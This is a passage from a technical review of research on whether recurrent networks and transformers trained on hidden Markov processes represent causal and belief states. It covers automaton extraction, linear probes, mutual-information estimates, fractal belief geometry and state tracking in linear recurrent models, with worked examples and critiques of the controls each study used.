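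A version of the argument holds under stricter conditions. The noise must be bounded, the process must have finitely many causal states, and the network's probabilities must stay within a fixed tolerance of the correct ones after every possible past. For any two causal states, some continuation must also lead to next-symbol probabilities that differ by more than twice the tolerance. No network state can then represent two causal states, so the regions are again separate. Ordinary training on log-likelihood or squared error does not require the network to stay within a fixed tolerance after every past.

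Some researchers extracted finite-state machines from networks trained to predict. Tiňo and Köteles did so in 1999 with symbol sequences from chaotic systems. Jacobsson (2005) classified and reviewed extraction methods in *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*, then developed an algorithm that builds a finite-state description from a network's behaviour without using its weights or layout. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied this algorithm to a network trained on a language prediction task in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced the fixed grid over hidden states with queries to the trained network.

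## Later tests for causal and belief states inside trained networks

From 2017, researchers compared causal and belief states with the hidden states of larger trained networks, including networks that choose actions. The claim that such a network "has" the belief state can mean four things:

- Decodability means that a decoder trained on the hidden state can recover the belief.
- Minimality means that the hidden state holds no information about the past beyond the belief.
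- Matching geometry means that distances between hidden states correspond to distances between beliefs.
- Use means that the network's predictions depend on the encoded belief, so changing it inside the network changes the predictions accordingly.

A network with two nodes shows how these can come apart on the Even Process:

h₁′ = x(1 − h₁)

h₂′ = x

The node h₁ tracks parity, and h₂ copies the latest symbol. From the first 0 onward, the network has only three hidden states:

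| Past | Causal state | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 0 | A | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| Ends in an even run of 1s | A | (0, 1) | 1/4 |
| Ends in an odd run of 1s | B | (1, 1) | 1/4 |

The belief can be decoded from the hidden state, because h₁ is 0 in causal state A and 1 in B. But the hidden state is not minimal, since its entropy is 1.5 bits and that of the causal states is 0.811 bits. The other 0.689 bits record whether the process arrived in A on a 0 or on a 1, which makes no difference to the future.

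The distances between hidden states do not match the causal states either. The hidden state (0, 1) is equally far from (0, 0), which represents the same causal state, and (1, 1), which represents the other one.

Whether the network uses the parity depends on its readout. If the readout depends on h₁, flipping h₁ after a 0 changes the predicted probability of another 0 from 2/3 to almost zero. If the readout depends only on h₂, flipping h₁ changes no prediction, and the network's accuracy is at most 2/3. A decoder would find the parity equally well in both cases.

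An untrained network can also pass a test of decodability, so a study needs an untrained control to show that training produced the match.

### Extracting automata with queries

The query method of Weiss and colleagues builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query requests the label of one string, which the trained network can supply directly. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings.

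Equivalence queries are the hard part, because nobody can check every string. Weiss and colleagues answer them using a finite abstraction of the network's continuous state space. They report that the method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended the approach to automata that assign numerical weights to strings, including probabilistic automata, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019). In the algorithm from *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024), a membership query returns a string's weight, and a failed equivalence query returns a string to which the proposed automaton gives the wrong weight.

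For the Even Process, starting in state A, the weight of a string can be its probability. A few membership queries then separate the causal states:

| String so far | Its weight | Weight with a 0 added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/3 |

The ratio is the probability that the next symbol is 0. It is the same after the empty string, 0 and 11, which all lead to state A, and different after 1, which leads to state B.

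A trained network would give ratios such as 0.66 and 0.67 where the true values are equal, so a researcher has to decide how large a difference to ignore. That choice can determine the size of the automaton. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, an automaton with five states can keep every probability within 0.05 of the true value by counting 1s up to four and then always giving the next 0 a probability of 0.45. The same design needs 25 states to stay within 0.01. The size of the extracted automaton would therefore depend on the tolerance even if the network predicted this source perfectly.

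Queries show which differences between pasts affect the network's outputs. The hidden state must contain those differences, since the past can affect later outputs only through it. But queries cannot test whether the hidden state is minimal, that is, whether it contains only those differences. In the two-node network with a readout on h₁, the hidden states (0, 0) and (0, 1) give the same outputs after every continuation, so L* would merge them and would not detect the extra 0.689 bits. Queries also cannot show the geometry of the hidden states.

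### Merging the states of a trained predictor

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, looked for causal states in environments where an agent acts. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent's action affects how the hidden state changes, and the agent receives observations and rewards. The past therefore includes actions as well as observations.

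They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to predict the next observation, then replaced its continuous states with a finite set of discrete ones. They then trained new agents on either the continuous or the discrete states and compared the agents' rewards. The approach relies on Shalizi and Crutchfield's lemma that states which predict as well as the whole past must refine the causal states.

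One of their methods for making the states discrete was k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups so as to minimize the squared distances to the group averages. Because it groups states by distance, it can lose information contained in the network's states. With two clusters, k-means applied to the two-node network above puts (0, 1) with (1, 1), because this gives an average squared distance of 0.125, compared with 0.167 for grouping by causal state. The clusters then distinguish the last symbol but not the parity. With three clusters no information is lost, but one causal state is still split between two clusters.

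Their other method trains a layer of three-valued neurons so that predictions from the discrete states match those of the original network. Matching predictions is closer to the definition of causal states, but matching only the next prediction can still wrongly merge states, such as states 1 and 3 in the Reber grammar.

The main test was a grid in which an agent had to collect a key and then pass through a door. The agent saw its position but not whether it held the key, so it had to remember having visited the key's location. It lost 0.1 points per step and gained 0.5 for the key and 1 for the door. With k-means clustering, the average rewards were as follows:

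| Information given to the agent | Method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous GRU state | Q-network | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Clusters of GRU states | Q-network | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Clusters of GRU states | Shortest-path search | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True state, including the key | Q-network | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| History of observations | Q-network | −0.91 | 0.23 |
| Current observation | Q-network | −9.46 | −9.48 |
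| Current observation | Recurrent Q-network | −9.75 | −5.63 |

A Q-network estimates the future reward of each action, and the recurrent version has to learn what to remember using only the rewards. The shortest-path search needs no training. It treats the clusters as nodes in a graph and the observed transitions as edges. Its success in both layouts is the best evidence that the clusters contained the information the task required. The Q-network probably had a poor average in the second layout because it had difficulty learning from the clusters.

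The rewards do not establish that the method reconstructs the correct latent states, although Zhang and colleagues describe the discrete results as confirming this. An agent could take the same route to the door using clusters that split each true state into several. The true states of the grid are known, so Zhang and colleagues could easily have compared the clusters with them, but they do not report doing so. They also do not report the rewards of an agent trained on the states of an untrained GRU, which might also have retained a trace of the key.

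Other tests showed that making the states discrete can lose information. Agents in the grid earned less from discrete states produced by three-valued neurons than from continuous states, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this method lost some of the required information. In the harder of two simple stochastic processes, where the next symbol depended on one several steps back, an agent earned 54.6 points per episode from continuous states and 49.2 from discrete ones.

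They dropped the discrete step for video games. In ten Atari games where each frame had a 50% chance of being blank, their agents had the highest average score in seven. This result shows that training a network to predict gives it a useful memory, but the experiment did not test whether that memory consists of causal states.

### Comparing LSTMs with Bayesian predictors

A more direct comparison is possible when the optimal predictor is a known machine with its own states. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used 14 tasks of this kind. In the simplest, each episode consisted of 20 tosses of a coin with a new, randomly drawn bias, and an LSTM had to predict each toss. This is a hidden Markov process whose hidden state, the coin's bias, stays fixed within an episode.

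If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after a heads in n tosses is

Pr(heads) = (a + 1)/(n + 2)

The belief about the bias depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, but it can't be recovered from the latest prediction alone. The probability of heads is 1/2 both before any toss and after one head and one tail, but a head on the next toss raises it to 2/3 in the first case and only to 3/5 in the second. Over an episode there are 231 possible pairs of counts and about 2.1 million possible histories, so a network could predict perfectly while storing far more than it needs.

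Nine other tasks involved predicting draws from different kinds of random variable, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The LSTM layer had 32 nodes for prediction and 256 for bandits. Over ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal predictors. Feedforward networks that saw only a short window of the past did much worse. A window as long as the episode nearly closed the gap in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off.

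To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that both the transitions and the outputs agree. For real-valued states they relaxed this to an approximate version:

1. Feed the LSTM and the Bayesian predictor the same inputs and record their states.
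2. Train a small feedforward network to translate one machine's states into the other's.
3. On new episodes, measure how far the translated states are from the actual ones (the state error).
4. Calculate outputs from the translated states and compare them with the outputs of the original machine (the output error).

Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian predictor tests whether the predictor's state can be decoded from the LSTM's. Both errors were low in almost all tasks. But in many cases the state error was no lower for trained LSTMs than for untrained ones, so a low state error alone is not strong evidence of learning. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large untrained network maps almost every history to its own state, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from that state.

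Translating in the opposite direction, from the Bayesian predictor's state to the LSTM's, tests whether the LSTM's state is minimal. The Bayesian predictor keeps only counts, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. If the LSTM has a different state for each, no translation from the Bayesian state can produce both. The output error in this direction was not negligible, and Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs probably store more than the counts. They note that nothing in the training rewards a network for discarding the excess. This agrees with the information-bottleneck result that merging equivalent pasts requires a positive penalty on memory.

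Their method allows another explanation. They translated only the two to four directions, depending on the task, in which the LSTM's states varied most, and set all the others to their average values. In the trained networks, these directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation. If the LSTM's states lie on a curved surface, the remaining directions also depend on the counts. Replacing them with averages could then cause an output error even in a network that stored only the counts.

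In the same figures, the leading directions already accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation before training, so a hidden state that varies in only a few directions is not a sign that a network has learned the belief.

Placing a translated state in the LSTM and calculating its output is an intervention, so it also provides some evidence about whether the LSTM uses the information in that state. Where the output was correct, the LSTM's prediction depended on the leading directions as the Bayesian predictor's state required. The evidence about geometry is weaker because the translator had three hidden layers and could undo large distortions, so a low error does not imply that distances between states are similar. Mikulik and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, from plots of the two leading directions.

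### Mutual information between hidden states and beliefs

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tracked the amount of information about the belief during training. One environment was a T-shaped maze. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a signal showing whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and it must remember this until it reaches the junction.

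They trained five types of gated recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to estimate the future reward of each action. At intervals during training, they calculated the exact belief with Bayes's rule and estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's hidden state. In environments with continuous states, they approximated the belief with a set of random samples.

The estimate comes from another neural network, which receives a hidden state h and a belief b and returns a number F(h, b). Training maximises

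average of F over true pairs − ln(average of e^F over shuffled pairs)

In a shuffled pair, the hidden state and the belief come from different moments, so they are unrelated. Apart from sampling error, this difference never exceeds the true mutual information (in nats), and a better F brings it closer. The estimate therefore depends on both how much information the hidden state contains about the belief and how well the estimator extracts it.

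In a maze with a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 102 states before the end, so the belief can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, the limit was 7.66 bits and the best agents reached about 7.0. Information and reward rose together during training, with linear correlations between 0.53 and 0.82 in five environments, including a mountainside where the agent observed only its approximate altitude.

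No agent in either maze reached the maximum reward when its hidden state shared less than about 5 bits with the belief. Acting optimally requires much less, because an agent can move right until it sees the junction and then follow the remembered signal. In the shorter maze, this strategy needs only about 1.14 shared bits, of which 1 bit is for the signal and 0.14 bits are for whether the agent is at the junction, which is one of 51 equally visited positions.

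The other bits probably come from the training objective. Future reward counts for less the further away it is, so a network must track its position in the corridor to estimate that reward accurately. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that estimating rewards generally takes more information than choosing the best action.

Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on histories from other policies, including one that chose every action at random, and the information still rose during training. The rise therefore cannot be due only to the agent visiting different places as it learns, which changes the range of beliefs that its hidden state could encode.

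Their main text gives no estimate for an untrained network. In the maze without random movements, an untrained network might already have a distinct state for almost every history, so the true mutual information might have been high before training. Training would then have made the belief easier to extract without adding information.

The correlation between mutual information and reward does not show that the network uses the belief either, because both increase with training. Lambrechts and colleagues propose training networks to increase the mutual information directly. If reward then improved, that would be stronger evidence that encoding the belief helps.

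In another experiment, which bears on minimality, the agent also received noisy observations of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As GRUs learned, they encoded more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. These changes continued long after the agents had reached the best policy in the maze. Some irrelevant information remained, however, and with four such variables it still exceeded the relevant information because the drifting variables were so unpredictable.

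Networks can therefore discard some unnecessary information without an explicit penalty on memory, but the training objective determines which information is unnecessary. A network trained to predict every observation, like Zhang's GRU, would have to keep its belief about the drifting variables.

The three studies of hidden states tested different claims:

| Claim or control | Zhang and colleagues | Mikulik and colleagues | Lambrechts and colleagues |
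|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Indirectly, through rewards | Yes, with a trained translator | Yes, through mutual information |
| Minimality | No | Yes, and it probably failed | Partly, with irrelevant variables |
| Geometry | No | By eye only | No |
| Use | No | Partly, with translated states | Only a correlation with reward |
| Untrained control | None reported | Yes | No estimate in the main text |

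The query method compares outputs, so it does not fit this table. An untrained control also matters less for this method because the method detects only information that affects those outputs. None of the three studies measured geometry, which later became central to work on transformers.

### Networks with predictive states built in

Other researchers designed the network's state to be a prediction, so the network did not have to discover a suitable state itself. A predictive state describes the past only through the probabilities of future observations. *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) identifies this reliance on observable quantities as the main characteristic of predictive state models and notes that it lets researchers train them by ordinary supervised learning.

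The Even Process needs only one number, the probability p that the next symbol is 0. After a 0, p becomes 2/3. After a 1, Bayes's rule gives

p′ = (2/3 − p)/(1 − p)

An observer who joins midway starts with p = 1/2. From the first 0 onward, p is always either 2/3, which corresponds to causal state A, or 0, which corresponds to causal state B. The update rule doesn't refer to A or B, but p contains the same information as the belief state, because the probability of being in A is 3p/2.

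*Predictive State Recurrent Neural Networks* (Downey, Li and colleagues, 2017) builds recurrent networks on this idea. Their updates are bilinear, multiplying entries of the state by entries of the observation, as in second-order networks. This form is derived from Bayesian updates, in which the observation gates the belief. The networks outperformed several common alternatives on four datasets.

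*Predictive-State Decoders* (Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2017) adds a training signal to standard recurrent networks to encourage hidden states from which future observations can be predicted. The paper reports better results than the same networks achieve without this signal, with fewer training iterations and less data. The signal does not penalise hidden states for containing more information than the predictions require.

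*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) divides a recurrent network's state into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The parts of the network that choose and evaluate actions receive only these two quantities, not the raw hidden state. This design ensures that the network uses its encoded belief, but training still has to make that belief accurate.

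## Transformer experiments on the same kinds of process

A transformer computes each prediction from all the symbols in a window of limited length, rather than from a state that it updates with each symbol. Each position starts with a list of numbers that encodes its symbol and its place in the window. Each layer then adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

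Each layer has two parts. The attention part takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It may take several such averages, called heads. The feedforward part is a small network that works on each position separately. A readout turns the final residual stream into probabilities for the next symbol.

The argument for expecting belief states is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network has no access to earlier symbols, so its state has to hold everything about them that later predictions require. A transformer can attend to any earlier symbol in its context window, so it does not need to store a summary at each position. It also computes in only as many sequential steps as it has layers, while a recurrent network takes one step per symbol.

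### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looks for belief states in transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. Its main source is mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the system stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

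No symbol reveals the state for certain, so an observer's belief about it is not limited to a few values. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states. An A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A moves it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B would move it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal inside the triangle of probability distributions over the three states.

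The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten symbols. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream for every possible input. They then fitted a linear probe, using linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the true beliefs. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which means a typical probability was off by about 0.02.

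Controls suggest that the probe found the fractal in the transformer's activations rather than producing it through the flexibility of its 64 inputs. When Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the transformer's inputs and tested it on the rest, the error hardly changed. When they kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fit was also poor early in the transformer's training and improved as its predictions did.

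Part of the result follows from good prediction alone. If η_A is the believed probability of the state that favours A, then for mess3

Pr(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 η_A

The same formula holds for B and C, so the three next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. Any transformer that predicts mess3 well must therefore have the belief in its final layer in some form. It is less obvious that a linear probe can recover it, because the readout computes logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) linearly, and the logarithm makes their relation to the belief considerably nonlinear.

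### States with equal next-symbol predictions

Mess3 cannot show whether a transformer stores more than its next prediction requires. Shai and colleagues therefore also used the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two coin tosses and then a symbol for whether they differed. The next symbol is a fair coin toss both before the first toss and after either result of it. These three causal states give the same next-symbol prediction but different probabilities for the symbols after that. An observer who joins midway also has to work out where the groups of three begin, which brings the number of belief states to 36.

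Probes on single layers, including the final one, failed to recover these beliefs, but a probe on all the layers together succeeded. The failure at the final layer makes sense, because only the next-symbol prediction has to reach the readout. Shai and colleagues compared distances between pairs of belief states in the transformer's representation with distances between the true beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. The R² was 0.31 when they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead of distances between the true beliefs.

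This is good evidence that the transformer represents states differently even when they give the same next-symbol predictions, but the controls are weaker than for mess3. The four layers contain 256 numbers in total, and there are at most 2,046 binary sequences of up to ten symbols, so this probe had far more freedom relative to its data than the mess3 probe did. The cross-validation and shuffling tests were done on mess3. But the probe's error on this process also fell as the transformer's predictions improved, which the probe's flexibility alone would not explain.

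A transformer can solve the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. The linear code in trained transformers is therefore an empirical finding rather than a requirement for accurate prediction. Shai and colleagues also note that they did not test whether their trained transformers perform Bayesian updates, and they did not alter the encoded belief to see whether the predictions changed.

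### How attention approximates the belief update

Bayes's rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers handle this difference. They trained the transformers on versions of mess3 with different values of x, the probability of moving to each of the other states, and α, the probability of emitting the current state's own symbol.

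Their proposal is that attention treats each past symbol as separate evidence. It starts from the long-run state probabilities π and adds one correction per symbol:

π + Σₙ [Pr(state now | symbol n steps ago) − π]

In mess3, the correction from a symbol shrinks by the factor ζ = 1 − 3x with each step into the past. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, this factor is 0.55, and the sum gives the following probabilities for the state that favours A:

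| Past | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| AAA | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| a long run of As | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overshoots because it counts each A in full, although the observer learns less from an A when the belief already favours that state. With the parameters of Shai and colleagues, the sum would give a "probability" of 1.29 after only two As.

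The trained transformers matched the proposal in detail. Attention weights decayed by a factor of roughly ζ per step and hardly depended on the symbols. The vectors that attention averaged pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. After attention, the residual stream formed a fractal that matched the sum and differed visibly from the true beliefs. The feedforward part then transformed this fractal into the fractal of true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found the closest match for α between 0.2 and 0.6. They could not explain why the initial vectors at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction.

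A linear recurrent network would compute the same sum. If s is the total correction so far and c(z) is the correction for the latest symbol z, then

s′ = ζ s + c(z)

This is the linear node from the earlier calculations, with recurrent weight ζ. On mess3, the attention part acts as a linear reservoir and the feedforward part as a nonlinear readout.

Piotrowski and colleagues made these fractals visible with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Because it doesn't use the true beliefs, it gives stronger evidence about geometry than a fitted probe does. Their results leave open whether the representation is minimal. A belief over three states has two free numbers, but for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 the first two components of the final residual stream explained only 77 per cent of its variation, and the third explained another 21 per cent. Either the residual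 stream represents the beliefs on a curved surface or it contains something besides the belief.

When x exceeds one third, ζ is negative, and a symbol's correction changes sign with every step into the past. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this alternation. At x = 0.5, transformers with one head had an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. With two heads, one handled even distances and the other handled odd distances, and their vectors pointed in opposite directions. The geometry then matched the exact beliefs again.

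### The same geometry in recurrent networks

Keenan Pepper reported in 2024 that recurrent networks also represent belief geometry. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) systematically compared transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simple tanh networks. Each network had four layers of width 64 and was trained on sequences of eight symbols. On mess3, a linear probe recovered the same fractal from all four types of network.

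The other sources in the study cannot come from any finite hidden Markov model. String probabilities follow the same formula as before, but the matrices T⁽ˣ⁾ may contain negative numbers as long as every string's probability is non-negative. One source, the Bloch Walk, has four symbols, and a single quantum bit could generate it. The optimal summary of its past is a point in a disc, with coordinates b_x and b_z. Only the mathematics of the source's smallest model is quantum; the data are ordinary symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers.

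Riechers and colleagues tested transformers and LSTMs on three sources. They compared the angles between pairs of true summaries with the angles between the probe's outputs and found an R² of at least 0.99. Probes on untrained networks fitted poorly, but the more flexible translator that Mikulik and colleagues had used earlier often decoded untrained LSTMs as well as it decoded trained ones.

As another control, Riechers and colleagues tried to recover the beliefs of a classical model that uses only the last three symbols. For the Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states, which equals the number of dimensions in a layer. The R² was between 0.42 and 0.56. This rules out one classical approximation, but a network might still use a different one.

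The Bloch Walk result is less surprising than it looks, because its summary is almost a linear function of the logits. With the parameters in the study,

Pr(0) = 0.25 + 0.069 b_z and Pr(1) = 0.25 − 0.069 b_z

The difference between the logits for 0 and 1 is therefore within 3 per cent of 0.55 b_z for every possible b_z. The difference between the logits for the other two symbols gives b_x in the same way. The recurrent networks had linear readouts, so any that predicted this source well had to pass the linear test.

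A source called FRDN is a harder test. It has only two symbols, so a next-symbol prediction is a single number, but the optimal summary of the past requires three numbers. Riechers and colleagues report that all four types of network represented this summary too. Together with the Random-Random-XOR result, this is the best evidence that training on the next symbol produces representations of the longer future. All these measurements used sequences of up to eight symbols, which are too short to show whether a recurrent network maintains the geometry over time.

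### A recurrent network that generates a hidden Markov process

A network that generates a process instead of predicting it does not need belief states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences resembling the output of hidden Markov models with two to five states. These networks received no symbols, so they had nothing to infer a state from.

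Without noise, the activity settled at a single fixed point. With noise, it moved around closed orbits, slowing down in regions that favoured particular outputs and passing quickly between them. Torre and colleagues confirmed by intervention that a small group of "kick neurons" started the transitions. For models whose states form a chain, networks produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the readout lined up with the orbit, rather than by adding a slow region for each extra state.

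The hidden states of the source therefore had no separate attractors in these networks. This does not conflict with Casey's theorem, which concerns networks that must track an automaton despite noise, whereas here the noise causes the transitions. One of the four measures of success compared whole sequences. The other three concerned single outputs and neighbouring pairs, and measures of this kind cannot distinguish the Random-Random-XOR process from coin tosses.

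### Transformers and recurrent networks on longer sequences

Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, compared one-layer recurrent networks with transformers of one to seven layers on sequences of 120 symbols. They generated five million training sequences for each process. In some tasks the models predicted the next observation. In others they were trained to output the true belief states, which tests whether a model can compute beliefs but not whether it would form them without being shown the correct ones.

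The recurrent networks learned faster than the transformers and were at least as accurate on every task. Their error stayed below 0.05 at all lengths up to 120. For most tasks, error was measured as half the summed differences between predicted and correct probabilities. The transformers' success depended on how long a symbol continues to matter. For randomly drawn hidden Markov models, where only recent symbols have much influence, a fixed number of layers was enough at any length.

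In the cyclic models, each symbol moves the system one step around a cycle through all its states, and the order of the cycle depends on the symbol, so every past symbol affects the present state. The sequence length that transformers could handle grew at least exponentially with the number of layers, roughly doubling with each added layer.

Hu and colleagues explain the doubling with a construction in which the first layer computes the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, the next layer combines pairs into fours, and so on. They prove that log₂ T layers, rounded up, are enough for T symbols if the hidden transitions are deterministic, so seven layers cover 128 symbols. With random transitions, their construction needs about T bits of precision per number, because the matrix products shrink exponentially. Second-order recurrent networks have the same problem if they omit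 the division in Bayes's rule.

Trained transformers did not always achieve what the construction allows. In a task that required multiplying a vector by a sequence of matrices, the seven-layer transformer failed beyond 25 symbols, even after changes to the training schedule and more passes through the data. In a harder cyclic model, the system's state is visible only rarely, after a signal symbol. No transformer learned this model, even on short sequences, but the recurrent networks did.

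Hu and colleagues greatly improved the performance of shallow transformers on two of the other tasks by feeding the models' output back in as input every 8 or 12 symbols. This makes the transformer partly recurrent but slows training. It did not help with the harder cyclic model, where the training data contain too little information about the hidden state.

### Parity, shortcuts and the sign flip

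The doubling construction is a shortcut, meaning that a few parallel layers replace a long series of state updates. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that shortcuts are widespread and that for some automata the number of layers does not have to grow with sequence length. They also found that transformers learn shortcuts through ordinary training.

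Parity has a simple shortcut solution. Attention with equal weights computes the share of 1s in the sequence, and the feedforward part turns this share into "odd" or "even", without flipping a state at each 1. For a sequence of T symbols, the feedforward output has to switch between "odd" and "even" T times as the share goes from 0 to 1, so training on short sequences doesn't teach a transformer the extra switches that longer ones need. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on such shortcuts in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, note that the learned shortcuts do poorly on sequences unlike the training data.

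Grazzi and colleagues studied linear recurrent models such as Mamba and DeltaNet, which developers use as faster alternatives to transformers on long sequences. With a single number as its state, such a model computes

h′ = a(x) h + b(x)

The update is linear in the old state, which allows parallel training, but the factors a and b can depend on the symbol. The one-node network for the Even Process, h′ = x(1 − h), already has this form, and it differs from the parity solution of Grazzi and colleagues only in what happens on a 0:

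| Task | a(0) | b(0) | a(1) | b(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 1s so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Even Process | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In both cases a 1 replaces h with 1 − h, which requires multiplying h by −1. Mamba and similar models restrict this factor to values between 0 and 1, so during a run of 1s the state either moves steadily towards a limit or keeps growing. With finite precision it eventually stops changing, and the model can no longer track parity.

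Sarrof and colleagues had proved this for models whose nodes do not mix, and Grazzi and colleagues extended the proof to models that multiply the state by a full matrix. Such a model can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. The same restriction applies to the Even Process, because predicting it also requires tracking parity through arbitrarily long runs of 1s. This is also why a linear node needed a weight near −1 to predict that process.

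Letting the eigenvalues range from −1 to 1 solves this problem. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on parity with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. Models with the usual range did no better than guessing, while those with the wider range made no errors. Language models with the wider range and up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably and did about as well as the originals on ordinary text, and DeltaNet did better on code and mathematics. Counting modulo 3 is harder because it also requires non-triangular matrices.

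### What the earlier work anticipated

Pollack's fractals resemble the one in mess3 transformers, since both come from repeatedly applying one map per symbol. But his work did not predict the mess3 fractal, and his tasks did not require a fractal. For mess3, the fractal's shape and the position of each past sequence of symbols in it follow from the theory of belief updates, which came from the study of optimal observers rather than networks.

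The older work is closer to the intermediate fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention. Both that fractal and the Cantor set of an untrained linear node arrange pasts by their most recent symbols. In the transformer, the feedforward part then turns this arrangement into the beliefs, a step with no counterpart in the older work.

For recurrent networks, Shalizi and Shalizi's result on summaries of the past predicted that beliefs would be decodable. Mikulik and colleagues and Lambrechts and colleagues had found them in gated recurrent networks before anyone looked in transformers. The proof does not carry over to transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiment tested a hypothesis that the theory only suggested. For the Random-Random-XOR process, the transformer's final layer did not contain the full belief, which it would have done if it had to act like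 a recurrent state. The earlier theory also gave no reason to expect that a linear probe would be enough to decode beliefs.

Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield had already proved, with a Fano bound that covers fixed-window transformers, that a finite window limits prediction accuracy. The transformer experiments do not test this bound. Shai and colleagues and Riechers and colleagues compared the networks with beliefs calculated from the same short windows, so they did not count the missing past as a source of error. Hu and colleagues' transformers failed even with all the relevant symbols in view, because of limits in depth and training, which the bound does not address.

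The early experiments gave general reason to expect a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns in training. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that training time grew exponentially when the first letter of a string mattered only at the end. In the harder cyclic model, a long stretch of symbols also passes before the training signal depends on the state, but here the recurrent networks learned the task and the transformers did not.

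Marzen and Crutchfield's 2022 results suggested that LSTMs predict even very small automata poorly, but later experiments cast doubt on this. The recurrent networks of Hu and colleagues came close to the correct probabilities on several structured processes, and the LSTMs of Riechers and colleagues represented the beliefs for their processes almost exactly. The studies used different processes and different amounts of data. Hu and colleagues trained on 600 million symbols per process, compared with 2,500 in the 2022 tests. Like Hahn and Futrell's results, these are evidence against the architecture being the cause of the LSTMs' failures on small automata. They leave open how well recurrent networks can learn large random machines, because none of these studies trained networks on processes with hundreds of causal states and no simpler description.
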